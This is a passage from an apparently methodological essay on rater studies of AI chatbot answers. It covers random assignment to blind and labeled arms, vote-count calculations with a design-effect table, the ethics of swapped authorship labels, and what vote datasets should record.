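Sometimes researchers can't blind raters. Nearly everyone who talked with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot knew it was AI, with or without a label. In such cases, it is more honest to report that the raters knew.

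### Assigning raters to blind and labeled arms

Researchers who need both kinds of answer, or don't know which they need, can randomly assign raters to a blind group or an open-label group.

A comparison site could do this by taking its ordinary battles and showing the names above the answers to a random half of visitors. Three details matter:

- The site should assign each visitor to one arm for good. Someone who saw names on Monday may recognize the styles on Tuesday.
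- Visitors should write their first question before any name appears, so that the two arms ask the same kinds of questions. Later questions may differ, because people may test a famous model harder, so the cleanest comparison uses votes cast after the first answer.
- The analysis should include ties. If names lead more people to call a tie, comparing only the decisive votes would compare different kinds of voters. Counting a tie as half a win keeps everyone in.

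The number of votes depends on the size of the shift that the researchers want to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the win rates in the two arms, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires

votes per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting the 7.5-point drop in the style experiment, from 55.3% to 47.8%, takes

7.84 × (0.247 + 0.250) / 0.075² ≈ 690 votes per arm

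A 3-point shift near an even split takes about 4,360, because halving the shift quadruples the number of votes.

These figures assume that every vote comes from a different person. Someone who dislikes AI text will tend to vote against it every time, so their fifth vote adds less information than their first. If each rater casts *m* votes and the correlation between two votes by the same rater is ρ, the researchers should multiply the number of votes by

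1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The table shows the result for five votes per rater and a correlation of 0.1. That correlation is invented, and a pilot study should supply the real one.

| Comparison | Shift | Votes per arm, one per rater | Votes per arm, five per rater | Raters per arm, five votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-label against swapped-label | 13.7 points | 200 | 280 | 57 |
| Blind against open-label | 7.5 points | 690 | 970 | 194 |
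| Blind against open-label | 3 points | 4,360 | 6,100 | 1,220 |

Haverals and Martin had about 930 votes per condition from about 185 people, close to the minimum needed to detect the 7.5-point shift under these assumptions. Each extra vote from the same person adds less information. If the correlation between one rater's votes is 0.1, that rater counts for at most ten independent votes, so detecting a 3-point shift takes at least 436 raters per condition.

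A study sized to detect a large shift gives little information about a small one. With 690 independent votes per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so if the measured difference is zero, the true difference could still be a loss of 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo points.

Measuring the pull of every name on a leaderboard would be expensive. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and 8,720 votes on each (4,360 in each arm) would come to more than ten million. The researchers could instead assume that a name has the same pull against every rival and estimate one pull per model. Each vote involves two models, so the total is

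50 × 4,360 × 2 arms / 2 models per vote = 218,000 votes

That is nearly as many as the 240,000 that Chiang and colleagues reported for Arena's first nine months. A company comparing only its new version with the old one needs votes on a single pair, or 8,720 votes to detect a 3-point shift.

### The price of false labels

In the first row of the table, swapped labels roughly double the shift, so researchers need less than a third as many votes to show that labels matter. The drawback is that some raters read something false.

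In a paid study, researchers can manage the deception of swapped labels with ethics approval and a debriefing. Participants should also be able to withdraw their answers. Researchers should count withdrawals in each arm, because people who feel tricked may withdraw mainly from the swapped-label arm and make the groups unequal.

A public site can hardly do the same. Many visitors would close the page before reading an explanation, and some would keep believing that one company's model had written a rival's bad answer. The false names could also spread into published data and mislead anyone who missed the note about them, for both models.

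People who learn in a debriefing that researchers lied about authorship may doubt the labels in later studies, and paid panels reuse the same people many times.

Some raters are also more likely than others to disbelieve a label. The frequent chatbot users in the study by Russell and colleagues would recognize most false "human" labels as false, so swapped labels work worst with the people who are hardest to blind. For them, comparing a blind group with a truthfully labeled group is better, even though it needs more raters.

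Researchers can sometimes vary the label without lying. If an AI system drafted a text and a physician revised it, "drafted with AI" and "revised by a physician" are both true, and researchers can show each label to a random half of the raters. Each label is incomplete, so researchers should still tell participants afterwards how the text was written.

### What a dataset should record

Someone who reuses a set of votes can't reconstruct what the voters knew unless the original collectors wrote it down. Each record, or the documentation if it applies to every record, should include:

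- the exact wording of any label, whether it was true, and whether the rater saw it before or after voting
- what the instructions mentioned about AI or about particular models
- who chose the models and the arm: the rater, the site, or a random draw
- the position of each answer, and the name of any model the rater had been talking to just before
- an anonymous identifier for the rater, so that analysts can account for repeated votes
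- which votes the collectors removed, such as those with identity leaks, and by what rule
- what the rater guessed about the source, if anyone asked, and how often they use AI for writing
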